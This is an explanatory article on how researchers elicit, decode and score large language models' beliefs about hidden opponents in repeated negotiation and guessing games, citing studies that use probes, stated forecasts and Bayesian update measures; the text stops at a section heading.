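# How large language models track beliefs about an opponent in repeated negotiation and guessing games

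## The games, and what it means to have a belief about an opponent

In a repeated game, the same players make the same kind of choice over many rounds, and before each choice they see some or all of what happened earlier. Economists and psychologists have long used such games to study how people learn about one another. More recently, researchers have had large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots, play these games. A program writes the rules and a log of past rounds into a prompt, and the model answers with a move or an offer. The opponent, often a short algorithm and sometimes another model, also moves, and the program adds the result to the log. Each new line of the log is evidence about the opponent's preferences, the rule it follows and its next move.

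In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over something the player cannot observe. A buyer who puts probability 0.7 on the seller accepting less than £90 has a belief in this sense, and so does a program that stores and uses that probability. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use the word this way for language models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, and warn that such a belief need not be one in the philosophy-of-mind sense. Researchers can ask a model for its probability, estimate it from the model's internal activations or infer it from the model's choices, and the three results can differ.

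### Six games

In the oldest of the guessing games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does, they all guess zero. But first-round guesses in the classic experiments cluster near 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). If the average is 37, the target is about 25, so zero is a bad guess. Players don't know how far the others will carry the reasoning. In repeated versions, they usually see the last round's average or winning number, a single figure that combines everyone's reasoning.

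Hide-and-seek is a simple form of the problem, with two players and two places. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models play it in matches of 50 rounds. The seeker gains a point when both players pick the same place and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponent's rule for choosing is hidden, and each round reveals one binary choice.

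Rock-paper-scissors adds a third option, so each round reveals one of three moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had players face algorithms that reason zero, one or two steps ahead, for 40 rounds each, without telling the players which algorithm they faced. They relabelled the moves J, Q and Z for the models, because LLMs favour some of the usual names over others. They also used an inspection game, in which an employee does best to work if the employer will inspect and to shirk otherwise.

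In the prisoner's dilemma the players' interests partly overlap. A common choice of payoffs is 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for the player who cooperated. Das, Dube and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, pit a language model against an opponent that follows one of five fixed strategies, and the model has to work out which:

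| Strategy | Rule | Best long-run reply |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | always cooperates | defect |
| ALLD | always defects | defect |
| RANDOM | cooperates half the time | defect |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | cooperates first, then copies the player's previous move | cooperate |
| GRIM | cooperates until the player defects once, then defects forever | cooperate, unless it is already too late |

Each round reveals one move, and what that move is worth as evidence depends heavily on what the player has been doing.

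When players haggle over a single price, they make offers instead of moves. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price, and each has a reservation price, the worst price it will accept. If the buyer will pay up to £100 and the seller will go down to £80, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and a sale at £85 is worth £15 to the buyer and £5 to the seller. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, they should walk away. Neither player can see the other's limit, urgency or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Each round, a player sees only the other's offer and a message, which may not be a reliable sign of stance. Offers are also ambiguous. If a seller never offers below its limit, an ask of £90 means its limit is at most £90, but an eager seller with a limit of £88 and a patient one with a limit of £70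 could both ask that much.

When two sides bargain over several issues, their priorities are hidden as well as their limits. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale together, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each side attaches private weights to the terms. A buyer who hardly minds waiting can accept slow delivery and ask for the extended warranty in return, and both gain if the seller cares more about delivery than about warranties. Successive offers show which terms the other side gives up easily and which it holds on to.

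### From history to payoff

All six games call for the same sequence of steps. Xie and colleagues write it out for hide-and-seek, going straight from history to a forecast. With the belief about the hidden cause as a separate step, the chain is

$$h_t \rightarrow \mu_t \rightarrow \hat q_t \rightarrow \mathrm{BR}(\hat q_t) \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow r_t$$

where $h_t$ is the log of completed rounds, $\mu_t$ the belief, $\hat q_t$ the forecast of the opponent's next move, $a_t$ the player's action and $r_t$ the payoff. BR stands for best response, the action with the highest expected payoff under the forecast:

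$$\mathrm{BR}(\hat q_t) = \arg\max_a \sum_o \hat q_t(o)\, u(a,o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the opponent's possible moves and $u(a,o)$ is what the player earns from each combination.

Any link can fail. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma has just defected against a tit-for-tat opponent. It may form the wrong belief from the history, misreading a recent run of mutual defections as a sign that it faces ALLD. It may identify tit-for-tat correctly but still expect cooperation next round because it fails to apply the rule to its own last move. It may predict the coming defection and defect in reply, which is right for a single round but wrong for a long game, because mutual cooperation yields 3 a round, mutual defection 1, and alternating between exploiting and being exploited an average of 2.5. The best response in this game depends on the opponent's whole strategy, since the player's action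 now affects what the opponent does later. The player may also work out that it should cooperate but name the other option because it tends to favour one label. The last link can fail by chance. A hider who goes left with probability 0.7 still goes right in about three rounds out of ten, and a seeker who did everything correctly loses those rounds.

Sobotka and colleagues group the failures into an observation-belief gap, between the truth and the belief a model forms from the log, and a belief-action gap, between that belief and the model's choice. Zhang and colleagues try to measure where the loss occurs. They wrote the opponent's code, so they can compute the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would hold after each offer and give these to the model. They count any gain in payoff over the model's unaided play as an inference gap. Next they reveal the opponent's true type, and the further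 gain is the payoff lost to uncertainty that would remain even with perfect inference. They attribute the remaining difference between the fully informed model and a computed optimal policy to a failure of control, because the model bargained badly despite knowing the opponent's type.

### Two ways to update

The standard for the step from history to belief is Bayes' rule. Its odds form compares two hypotheses, $A$ and $B$, in the light of new evidence $e$:

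$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(B\mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid B)}$$

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under $A$ than under $B$.

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma starts with equal probability on all five strategies, and both it and its opponent cooperate for four rounds. This rules out ALLD. RANDOM produces four cooperations in a row with probability 1/16, while ALLC, TFT and GRIM produce them with certainty, so each of those three is now 16 times as likely as RANDOM, with a probability of about 0.33. Forty more rounds of mutual cooperation would not separate the three, because they behave identically as long as the player cooperates. If the player defects once, ALLC still cooperates in the following round, while TFT and GRIM defect. If the player then goes back to cooperating, TFT resumes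 cooperating a round later and GRIM never does, so the test that distinguishes them may end cooperation for the rest of the game. A player that remains unsure which of the three it faces after a long run of mutual cooperation has therefore made no mistake, but scoring its belief only against the opponent's true strategy would count that uncertainty as an error.

Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood, which is how probable a given action is for each type of opponent. The five fixed strategies already specify this. In haggling, the player must assume how a seller with a given limit makes offers, and two careful reasoners with different assumptions will draw different conclusions from the same price.

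Fictitious play is a much cheaper way to learn. The player counts the opponent's past moves, treats the frequencies as the probabilities of the next move, and best-responds:

$$\hat q_{t+1}(o) = \frac{w_0(o) + n_t(o)}{\sum_{o'} \left[w_0(o') + n_t(o')\right]}$$

where $n_t(o)$ is the number of times the opponent has played $o$ so far and $w_0(o)$ is an optional starting count. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Learning in Repeated Games*, work through an example in matching pennies, which is hide-and-seek with coins. The matcher starts with counts of 1.5 for heads and 2 for tails, the other player with 2 and 1.5. Both play tails in round one, and the matcher wins. The loser's counts now favour tails, so it switches to heads. The matcher's counts still favour tails for two more rounds, and it loses both before its average catches up.

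Counting an opponent's past moves can be a form of Bayesian updating. If the opponent draws every move from one fixed distribution, a Bayesian with a suitable prior arrives at exactly the frequencies that counting gives. Fictitious play, which forms beliefs by counting, goes wrong when the opponent reacts to earlier moves, because it assumes the distribution is fixed.

### Reasoning about a reasoner

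Level-k reasoning describes opponents who may themselves reason about others. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on, so that $a^k = \arg\max_a u(a, a^{k-1})$. In the two-thirds game, if level 0 averages 50, the next levels guess about 33, 22 and 15. Reasoning more deeply is not always better, because the best guess is one step beyond the others. A choice also does not always identify a level. In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 favours rock, then level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) finds the same difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where every level above zero defects if each round is analysed by itself. The paper instead defines levels over whole strategies. Even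 then, two people may both choose to always defect, and only their beliefs distinguish their levels. The level-1 player expects opponents who pick a strategy at random, while the level-2 player expects opponents who always defect. For games with many rounds, Teo also distinguishes static players, who pick a level once and keep it, from dynamic players, who revise their view of the others as the game goes on.

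*The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) defines a family of simulated players that revise their beliefs about an opponent as they play. They are called k-ToM, after "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The simplest, 0-ToM, assumes that its opponent chooses moves at random, with probabilities that drift over time. After each round it shifts its estimate of those probabilities towards the move it has just seen, and it shifts further when it is less certain. If it assumes no drift, it plays essentially as fictitious play does. A 1-ToM player assumes that its opponent is a 0-ToM player. It uses both sides' past moves to estimate how fast the opponent learns and how noisily it chooses. From this it works out what the opponent now expects, predicts the opponent's next move, and responds to that move. For example, if a 0-ToM hider has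 seen the seeker go left three times, it expects left again and is about to hide on the right, so a 1-ToM seeker goes right. A player of order 2 or higher does not know which lower order its opponent is, so it keeps a probability for each.

### Three things called opponent modelling

Researchers use "opponent modelling" for at least three abilities. The first is predicting the opponent's next move, which often requires only a tally of past moves. The second is inferring a stable trait, such as a reservation price, a set of priorities or a fixed strategy like GRIM. A trait explains past moves and helps predict moves in new situations, such as after a first defection. The third and most demanding is tracking an opponent that is also learning. Its next move depends on what it expects of the player, and that expectation changes every round, partly because of what the player does.

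Even in hide-and-seek, predicting an opponent's next move is very different from tracking its beliefs. Xie and colleagues distinguish the probability that the opponent will choose a given place from the opponent's own estimate of where the player will go. They also constructed pairs of internal states that give the same probability now but update differently after the next move, so even knowing both figures at one moment may not be enough to keep up with a higher-order opponent. In their implementation, describing a player's state takes 2 numbers for 0-ToM, 13 for 1-ToM and 37 for 2-ToM.

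A good score is not evidence of any of the three. Suppose a hider goes left with probability 0.55. A seeker who forecasts 0.51 and one who forecasts 0.99 both go left, and both gain 0.10 points a round on average, or about 5 over a match, though the first forecast is off by 0.04 and the second by 0.44. A seeker who forecasts 0.49 is off by only 0.06 but goes right and loses 0.10 points a round on average. All forecasts on the same side of one half lead to the same best move, so the score can show only which side the forecast was on. A player may not need a forecast. Devaine and colleagues used a control opponent that goes left 65 per cent of the time, and a seeker who always goes left against it, without looking at the log, earns about 15 points in 50 rounds. Win-stay/lose-shift, the rule of repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost, always sends a seeker to the place the hider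 has just used, so it produces the same moves as predicting that the hider will stay put.

Researchers faced this problem before they studied it in language models. In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) had 39 primates from seven species look for fruit in one of a keeper's two hands, with the hand chosen by an algorithm. On average, the animals won against a biased random sequence and lost to both 0-ToM and 1-ToM. In simulations, a learner with no theory of mind produced this pattern, but so did a sophisticated learner that assumed the keeper was trying to help it. The researchers had to analyse the sequence of choices trial by trial to tell the two apart.

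In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) say strategic reasoning requires three connected parts: coherent beliefs about the other players, an evaluation of the available actions, and a choice based on those beliefs. In a repeated game, the player must also update its beliefs on the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and change its choice when its beliefs change. A heuristic is a simple rule for choosing from recent moves or salient numbers without inferring anything hidden about the opponent. Examples are win-stay/lose-shift and splitting the difference between the last two offers. Fictitious play is a borderline case. It involves a forecast and a best response, but the forecast uses only an average of the opponent's past play, so it needs to be ruled out as an explanation before a player is credited with deeper reasoning.

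Ruling out frequency copying requires histories on which the two accounts disagree. For example, two logs of the prisoner's dilemma could each show the opponent defecting in five of ten rounds. In one log the defections are scattered, while in the other each of the opponent's ten moves is the one tit-for-tat would have made. That second sequence is 1,024 times as probable under tit-for-tat as under RANDOM. Fictitious play forecasts an even chance of defection for both logs, but a player who has inferred tit-for-tat from the second expects the opponent to copy its last move, and so has a reason to cooperate. If a model's forecasts and choices differ between the logs in that way, frequency copying cannot explain the difference. If they are the same, a high score elsewhere is weak evidence that the model has inferred anything about its opponent.

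## How beliefs are read out and scored round by round

To compare a model's forecasts on two logs, researchers need a way to elicit those forecasts, a problem economists have also faced with people. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, distinguish the latent belief that drives a player's choices from the belief the player states and the belief a statistician infers from the player's moves. They treat the last two as estimates of the first, and see no reason to assume that the stated belief is the better estimate. With language models, researchers can also estimate the latent belief from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

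### Asking the model

The simplest way to read out a model's beliefs is to ask for them. A program gives the model the rules and the log, then asks how likely the opponent is to play A next, or which type the opponent is, instead of asking for a move. The model answers with one or more numbers. Sobotka and colleagues asked for one probability per move in JSON, a structured text format. Models sometimes wrote fractions such as 4/6 and 2/6, as a tally of six rounds would give.

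Researchers can ask the question in a separate copy of the prompt, so that neither the question nor the answer enters the game. But the model then works under a different instruction from the one it gets when it plays, and it may do a calculation to answer the question that it never does when choosing a move. A good answer therefore shows that the model can extract the information from the log when asked, but not that it does so without being asked.

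Researchers can avoid asking a separate question about a model's beliefs by including a belief field in its structured reply. In TERMS-Bench, the haggling benchmark that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, the model returns a message, an action and an estimate of the other side's reservation price, urgency and stance in every round. The replies therefore contain a complete record of how its beliefs change, alongside its offers.

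The order of the fields matters because a language model writes them in sequence, and each can depend on the ones before it. In one set-up, the model is asked for the opponent's strategy, the opponent's predicted next move, the best reply and then its own final move. The model can therefore base its move on its prediction, but Xie and colleagues, who designed the set-up, caution that this order does not prove the prediction caused the move. If the move came first, the stated belief could be a justification written afterwards.

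Malformed replies can change a score a lot. Xie and colleagues count a missing or unusable number as a squared error of 1, the largest possible. For one version of the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to report beliefs, 97 per cent of the replies were valid and had a mean squared error of 0.070. Including the other 3 per cent raised the mean squared error to 0.098.

### Reading beliefs from the reasoning

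Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can ask what the model would have answered at any point along the way. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The researcher cuts the reasoning after a chosen sentence, adds the opening of an answer ("The opponent's strategy is"), and compares the probabilities of the words that could follow:

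$$\hat b(z) = \frac{P(w_z \mid x, c)}{\sum_{z'} P(w_{z'} \mid x, c)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the reasoning up to the cut, and $w_z$ the word that names hypothesis $z$. Repeating the measurement after each sentence gives a belief trajectory within a single turn. Das, Dube and colleagues study how a model revises its understanding of an iterated game on this timescale.

The probability a model gives to an answer token is easy to mistake for its forecast. Suppose a model forecasts a 60 per cent chance that its opponent will go left, and a researcher asks it to name the opponent's next move. "Left" is the best answer, so the model may give that word a probability of 0.99, which would look wildly overconfident if read as the forecast. Xie and colleagues therefore distinguish the probability of an answer token from a probability that the model writes out as a decimal. Token probabilities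 are safer to use when the candidate words name fixed hypotheses, such as opponent types, but even then a model may give one label a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the game. Swapping the labels and averaging the results helps. Cutting the reasoning short also forces an answer at a point where the model would not otherwise have given one.

A second language model can instead read the reasoning and record which opponent types are mentioned, which are favoured and how confidently. This method works when the researcher has the text but not the probabilities or activations, and it can pick up hypotheses that nobody listed in advance. It also leaves the most room for interpretation. Reasoning often includes hypotheses that the first model hasn't adopted ("if this is GRIM, then..."), and the second model has to turn words like "probably" into numbers. If the second model can see the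 game log, it may work out the opponent's type for itself and attribute that conclusion to the first model. Hiding the log reduces this risk, though the reasoning usually repeats some of the moves.

Direct answers and reasoning texts can also both mislead, because a language model's account of itself can be plausible but have no causal connection to the computation behind its choice. Sobotka and colleagues point this out, citing earlier research.

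### Decoding beliefs from activations

A linear probe bypasses the model's words. Sobotka and colleagues had three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play simulated games, and recorded the activations in one layer at the last token before the model named its move. Call this vector $h$. The probe is the function

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

which takes a weighted sum of the activations for each hypothesis and rescales the sums into probabilities. For the repeated matrix games they collected 4,000 trials. They fitted $W$ and $b$ on 65 per cent of them to predict the true hidden variable, used 15 per cent to choose settings such as the layer, and tested the probe on the rest. They kept the probe linear because a more flexible predictor might solve the problem itself, instead of reading out what the model had already computed.

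The log is in the prompt, so the activations contain traces of every move, and a linear probe that adds up those traces will recover the opponent's move frequencies even if the model never computed them. As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor directly on the raw game information. It performed nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's mix of moves, but stayed near chance at predicting the opponent's type. A successful probe for type is therefore fairly good evidence that the model has transformed the log into something more useful, while a successful probe for move frequencies is weak evidence that the model does more than remember the moves.

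Comparing decoded beliefs with stated ones slightly favors the decoded ones, because researchers fit the probe to thousands of games labeled with the right answers, while the model gets no such practice at answering the direct question. The model also may not use the information in its activations when it chooses a move. Sobotka and colleagues define a decoded belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear readout can recover, whether or not the model uses it. To test whether it does, they add the probe's direction to the activations during play and check whether the moves change. Both decoding and this test require access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't offer.

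### Inferring beliefs from choices

An implied belief needs only the moves. The researcher assumes a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for turning them into choices, and then finds the settings under which the observed choices are most probable. In a game with two options, A and B, a common version is

$$P(a_t = A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}}, \qquad \hat q_{t+1}(o) = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{s}\, \mathbf 1[o_{t-s}=o]}{\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{s}}$$

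where $\Delta_t$ is how much more the player expects to earn from A than from B under the forecast $\hat q_t$, and $\lambda$ is how sharply the player responds to that difference. The setting $\gamma$ fixes how fast old moves lose weight. At $\gamma = 1$ the forecast is that of fictitious play, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the last move counts.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions and can be far off, as one experiment on people shows. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had students play a two-option game for 60 rounds against the same opponent and paid them to forecast the opponent's move before each round. The $\gamma$ values that best matched the stated forecasts clustered around 1, as if people weighed the whole history equally. The values fitted to the same people's choices averaged about zero, as if only the last round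 mattered. Neither describes the stated beliefs well, because the forecasts swung widely from round to round, while the beliefs predicted with a $\gamma$ near 1 stayed mostly flat.

Beliefs are hard to infer from choices because choices also reflect preferences and noise. Someone who cooperates may expect cooperation in return or may care about the other player's payoff. Gill and Rosokha needed data on beliefs as well as strategies for a similar reason. A fitted model can show which candidate rule best predicts a language model's moves, but not that the language model computes that rule.

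### Scoring forecasts and choices

When researchers have written the opponent's program, they know its true probability $q_t$ of making a given move in round $t$. They can compare the forecast $\hat q_t$ with that probability, or with the move $y_t$ that the program went on to make (1 if it made the move in question, 0 if not):

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (\hat q_t - q_t)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (\hat q_t - y_t)^2$$

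The first is the mean squared error and the second the Brier score. A researcher who doesn't know $q_t$, as with a human opponent, can still compute the Brier score, but it includes the luck of the draw. Its expected value in one round is

$$\mathbb E\left[(\hat q - y)^2\right] = (\hat q - q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and no forecaster can reduce the last term. Against an opponent that goes left with probability 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. With a gap that small, the perfect forecaster still does worse than the constant in about one 50-round match in twenty.

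Total variation distance compares whole distributions, over three moves, say, or twenty possible cards:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_o |p(o) - q(o)|$$

When the opponent has two possible moves, total variation distance is the gap between the forecast probability of either move and its actual probability. It grows in proportion to the error, whereas squared error weighs large misses more heavily. One forecast that is off by 0.4 and four that are each off by 0.1 both give a total variation distance of 0.4 in total, but their squared errors total 0.16 and 0.04.

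A benchmark may also have to combine different kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues average the error about the reservation price, the error about urgency and a Brier score for stance. A single average makes it easy to rank models, but it can improve when a model gets better at judging the opponent's stance and worse at estimating the reservation price, which matters most for the deal.

Expected regret scores the choice itself. It is the payoff a player gives up, on average, by choosing $a$ instead of the best action:

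$$R_t(a) = \max_{a'} \sum_o q_t(o)\,u(a',o) \;-\; \sum_o q_t(o)\,u(a,o)$$

If a hider goes left with probability 0.7, a seeker loses 0.4 points on average by going right and gains 0.4 by going left. Going right therefore has a regret of 0.8, even if the hider happens to go right in that round. The formula covers only one round, which is adequate for comparing single choices in hide-and-seek, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would give defection a perfect score against tit-for-tat.

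These errors mean little without a baseline. If an opponent's probabilities stay close to one half, always answering 0.5 will give a tiny squared error. In one test by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 (2026) reported what its opponent believed with a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 scored by a constant 0.5. A second baseline forecasts from the frequency of past moves, with one imaginary observation of each move added so that the first forecasts are not extreme. Beating the constant suggests that a model has learned something from the log, but only beating the frequency baseline suggests that it has learned more than how often each move was played. Both baselines need to be scored on the same rounds as the model, because some rounds are much easier to forecast than others.

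### Scoring the updates

A belief can be accurate at one moment and still have moved in the wrong way to get there, so a separate score looks at the changes. Suppose an opponent is one of two types. The first plays A with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.4, and both are equally likely at the start. The opponent plays A, A, B. Each A is twice as probable under the first type, so it doubles the odds, and the B is a third as probable (0.2 against 0.6), so it divides them by three. The odds in favour of the first type run 2, 4 and 4/3. Now suppose that a model reports 0.60, 0.65 and 0.62:

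| Round | Move | Correct belief in first type | Model's belief | Correct update | Model's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.67 | 0.60 | +0.69 | +0.41 |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.69 | +0.21 |
| 3 | B | 0.57 | 0.62 | −1.10 | −0.13 |

The last two columns give changes in the logarithm of the odds. On that scale Bayes' rule is plain addition, and the correct update depends only on the new move:

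$$\hat\Delta_t = \log\frac{\hat b_t(z)}{\hat b_t(z')} - \log\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(z)}{\hat b_{t-1}(z')}, \qquad \Lambda_t = \log\frac{\pi_z(o_t)}{\pi_{z'}(o_t)}$$

Here $\hat b_t(z)$ is the model's belief in type $z$ after round $t$, and $\pi_z(o_t)$ is the probability that type $z$ makes the observed move. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the ordinary correlation between $\hat\Delta$ and $\Lambda$. In the example it is about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The model updates in the right direction each time, but the line that best predicts its updates from the correct ones has a slope of only about 0.25, so its updates are much too small.

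The correlation and the slope have to be read together, because a model that made every update a tenth of the right size would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.1. A model that never updated its belief would have a slope of zero and an undefined correlation. Because each update starts from the model's own previous belief, a model with a badly wrong starting belief can score perfectly on both measures and still be wrong for many rounds.

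Scoring only accuracy would have missed the fault in the example. After round 3 the model's belief is only 0.05 from the correct one, because it rose too little and then fell too little. If the opponent is of the first type, the model's 0.62 is closer to the truth than a perfect reasoner's 0.57. Perfect updating does best on average over many games, but updating too little can score better in a single game, particularly just after a misleading move.

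Three updates are far too few for a meaningful correlation, so Sobotka and colleagues take the same round from many games (800 for the matrix games) and compute one BCC and one slope for that round. They can then plot how both change across rounds. When the belief comes from a probe, a low slope could also be caused by the probe itself. If the activations carry the information noisily, a well-fitted probe will give less extreme probabilities, and its updates may be too small even if the model's own are not.

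A model can also achieve high coherence just by counting moves. In the example, the correct log odds after any number of rounds are $0.69\,n_A - 1.10\,n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of As and Bs so far. A player needs only these two counts, so a good BCC against opponents who draw each move independently is weak evidence that a model could track an opponent who reacts.

### Does asking for a belief change play?

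Asking a player about its opponent may prompt some of the reasoning that the question was supposed to detect.

Experiments on people disagree about how often asking players for their beliefs changes how they play. Nyarko and Schotter ran their game with 28 players who stated beliefs and 26 who didn't, and concluded that asking made no real difference. Their statistics are slightly less clear. Choices matched the fictitious-play forecast in 55 per cent of rounds when players stated beliefs and 59 per cent when they didn't, and one of two joint tests for a change in behaviour gave a p-value of 0.0145, which researchers would normally call significant.

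Rutström and Wilcox used simulations to choose a game and sample size that could reveal whether asking players for their beliefs changes how they play. Pairs of students played 36 rounds of a lopsided matching game in which one player could win 19 units with one option and only 1 with the other. Some pairs stated no beliefs, some guessed the other's move without reward, and some gave probabilities and earned money for accuracy. Asking for beliefs did change play, but only for the player with the lopsided payoffs. Models of belief learning also fitted better when the experimenters had asked for beliefs. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the large prize attracts players automatically, and that being asked for beliefs makes them deliberate instead. When instinct and deliberation favor the same move, asking would not change play, which might explain why only some earlier studies found an effect.

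Language models can react much more strongly. Xie and colleagues compared replies that contained only a move with structured replies, in matches where scores range from −50 to 50. Against a 2-ToM opponent, the structured format improved GPT-5.4's result as hider by 9.0 points a match (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1) but did not clearly change its result as seeker. For the older Qwen2.5-32B, playing against win-stay/lose-shift, the same kind of format lowered the score by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because the Qwen runs also differed in other ways and the hider's instructions were ambiguous. The format also makes the model name a best reply, not just state a belief. Still, results from a model that fills in a belief field every round may not hold for the same model without one.

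At every round, researchers can ask a copy of a language model what it believes about its opponent, without the question or answer affecting the original's play. Nyarko and Schotter could not do this with human players. However, the copy may have formed the belief only because it was asked.

### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

Nyarko and Schotter's players chose the best response to their own stated belief about 75 per cent of the time. They chose the best response to fictitious-play beliefs, which are based on a tally of the opponent's past moves, around 55 per cent of the time, and random choice would give 50. The stated beliefs were thus more closely related to what players did, but they were slightly worse forecasts of what opponents did. Players earned $4.26 on average for their predictions and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the fictitious-play frequencies. The payment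 rule was quadratic, like the Brier score, so the wide swings in their forecasts cost them money.

People's choices matched their stated beliefs less often in games with more options. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 different games once each, with three options per player, and state what they expected the other player to do. The working-paper version (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2004) reports that people failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Noise alone did not explain this. People seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing, so their beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. If language models behave similarly, a sophisticated answer to a direct question about the opponent would overstate the reasoning behind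 their moves.

*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) reports how often people best-responded to their stated beliefs in seven studies. The rates range from 52 to 89 per cent, and the two highest come from games with two options, where chance is already 50 per cent. In the paper's own main experiment, 55 participants picked one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly chosen earlier participant had picked a different one. They best-responded to their stated beliefs about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Showing participants more of these earlier choices, up to 360, did not raise the rate.

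Wolff and Folli's explanation is that an unsure person has no single probability in mind. A slightly different number comes to mind each time the person needs one, so they can base their choice on one number and report another. In a further experiment, Wolff and Folli asked people for the same belief again after a seven-second pause, with no new information, and people often gave a different answer. If they are right, people sometimes seem not to act on their beliefs because those beliefs are unstable.

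The same check would be useful for language models, but it reveals little at the usual settings. Sobotka and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues run their models at temperature zero, where the model always outputs its most probable next token. Asking the same question twice should then give nearly identical answers, however unsettled the underlying forecast is. Rewording the question, or sampling several answers at a higher temperature, would better show how reliable a single reported number is.

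## How beliefs about a hidden opponent type change over rounds

In May 2026, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu published a study that tracks language models' beliefs about an opponent from round to round. They later added tests of frontier models. The main experiments test Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B (2025) and gpt-oss 20B (2025) in three games.

The simplest experiment uses a matrix game with two players and two options, A and B. A program randomly sets the payoffs and each player's fixed probability of choosing A, then plays up to 30 rounds for both players. Only then does the language model read the log and choose a move for the next round. The opponent never reacts to earlier moves, and the model cannot choose moves to learn more about the opponent, so the experiment tests only how well the model interprets the evidence it is given.

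The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker, a textbook game with two players and three cards. Three language models each hold one card from a set of 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card wins the pot. Each bet is evidence about the bettor's card. In The Chameleon, a party game, four models see the same list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is secret, but the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each model gives a one-word clue. The chameleon tries to guess the secret word, while the others try to identify the chameleon.

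### Decoded beliefs against stated ones

Sobotka and colleagues compared decoded and stated beliefs on five tasks. The models had to infer the opponent's mix of moves, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity, the secret word, and the Nash equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated beliefs on every task except the secret word. The models' stated equilibria were less accurate than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

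The secret word may be an exception because its decoder apparently wasn't trained on labelled games, as the probes were. The published settings for the secret word include a choice of layer but no training settings. Training may therefore account for part of the advantage elsewhere.

The gap between decoded and stated beliefs remained when the prompt described the players as chief executives choosing business strategies. In most cases, it also appeared in smaller Qwen3 models and in versions without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

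### Combining several inferences

In another set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers varied how much the model had to work out to identify the type. In the easiest version, the prompt gives each type's strategy. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with 0.63, so the model only has to compare the log with two numbers. In a harder version, every round is red or blue, and each type has a separate strategy for each colour. In the hardest version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the model has to work out how each type would play before comparing the types with the log.

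Accuracy fell below 65 per cent with the coloured rounds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With payoffs alone, it levelled off or fell further, in some cases nearly to chance. A nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the limits of a linear probe do not explain the decline.

The coloured rounds are clearer evidence of a weakness than the payoff version, because a perfect reasoner should do better with colours than without. Two pairs of strategies give a better chance that at least one pair separates the types. The payoff version can be harder even for a perfect reasoner. In one of the published prompts, equilibrium play means choosing A about half the time for one type and 70 per cent of the time for the other. Those strategies are much closer together than 0.28 and 0.63, so each move provides only about a third as much evidence. The prompt also doesn't tell the model that its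 opponent plays the equilibrium.

### Could the probe be doing the inferring?

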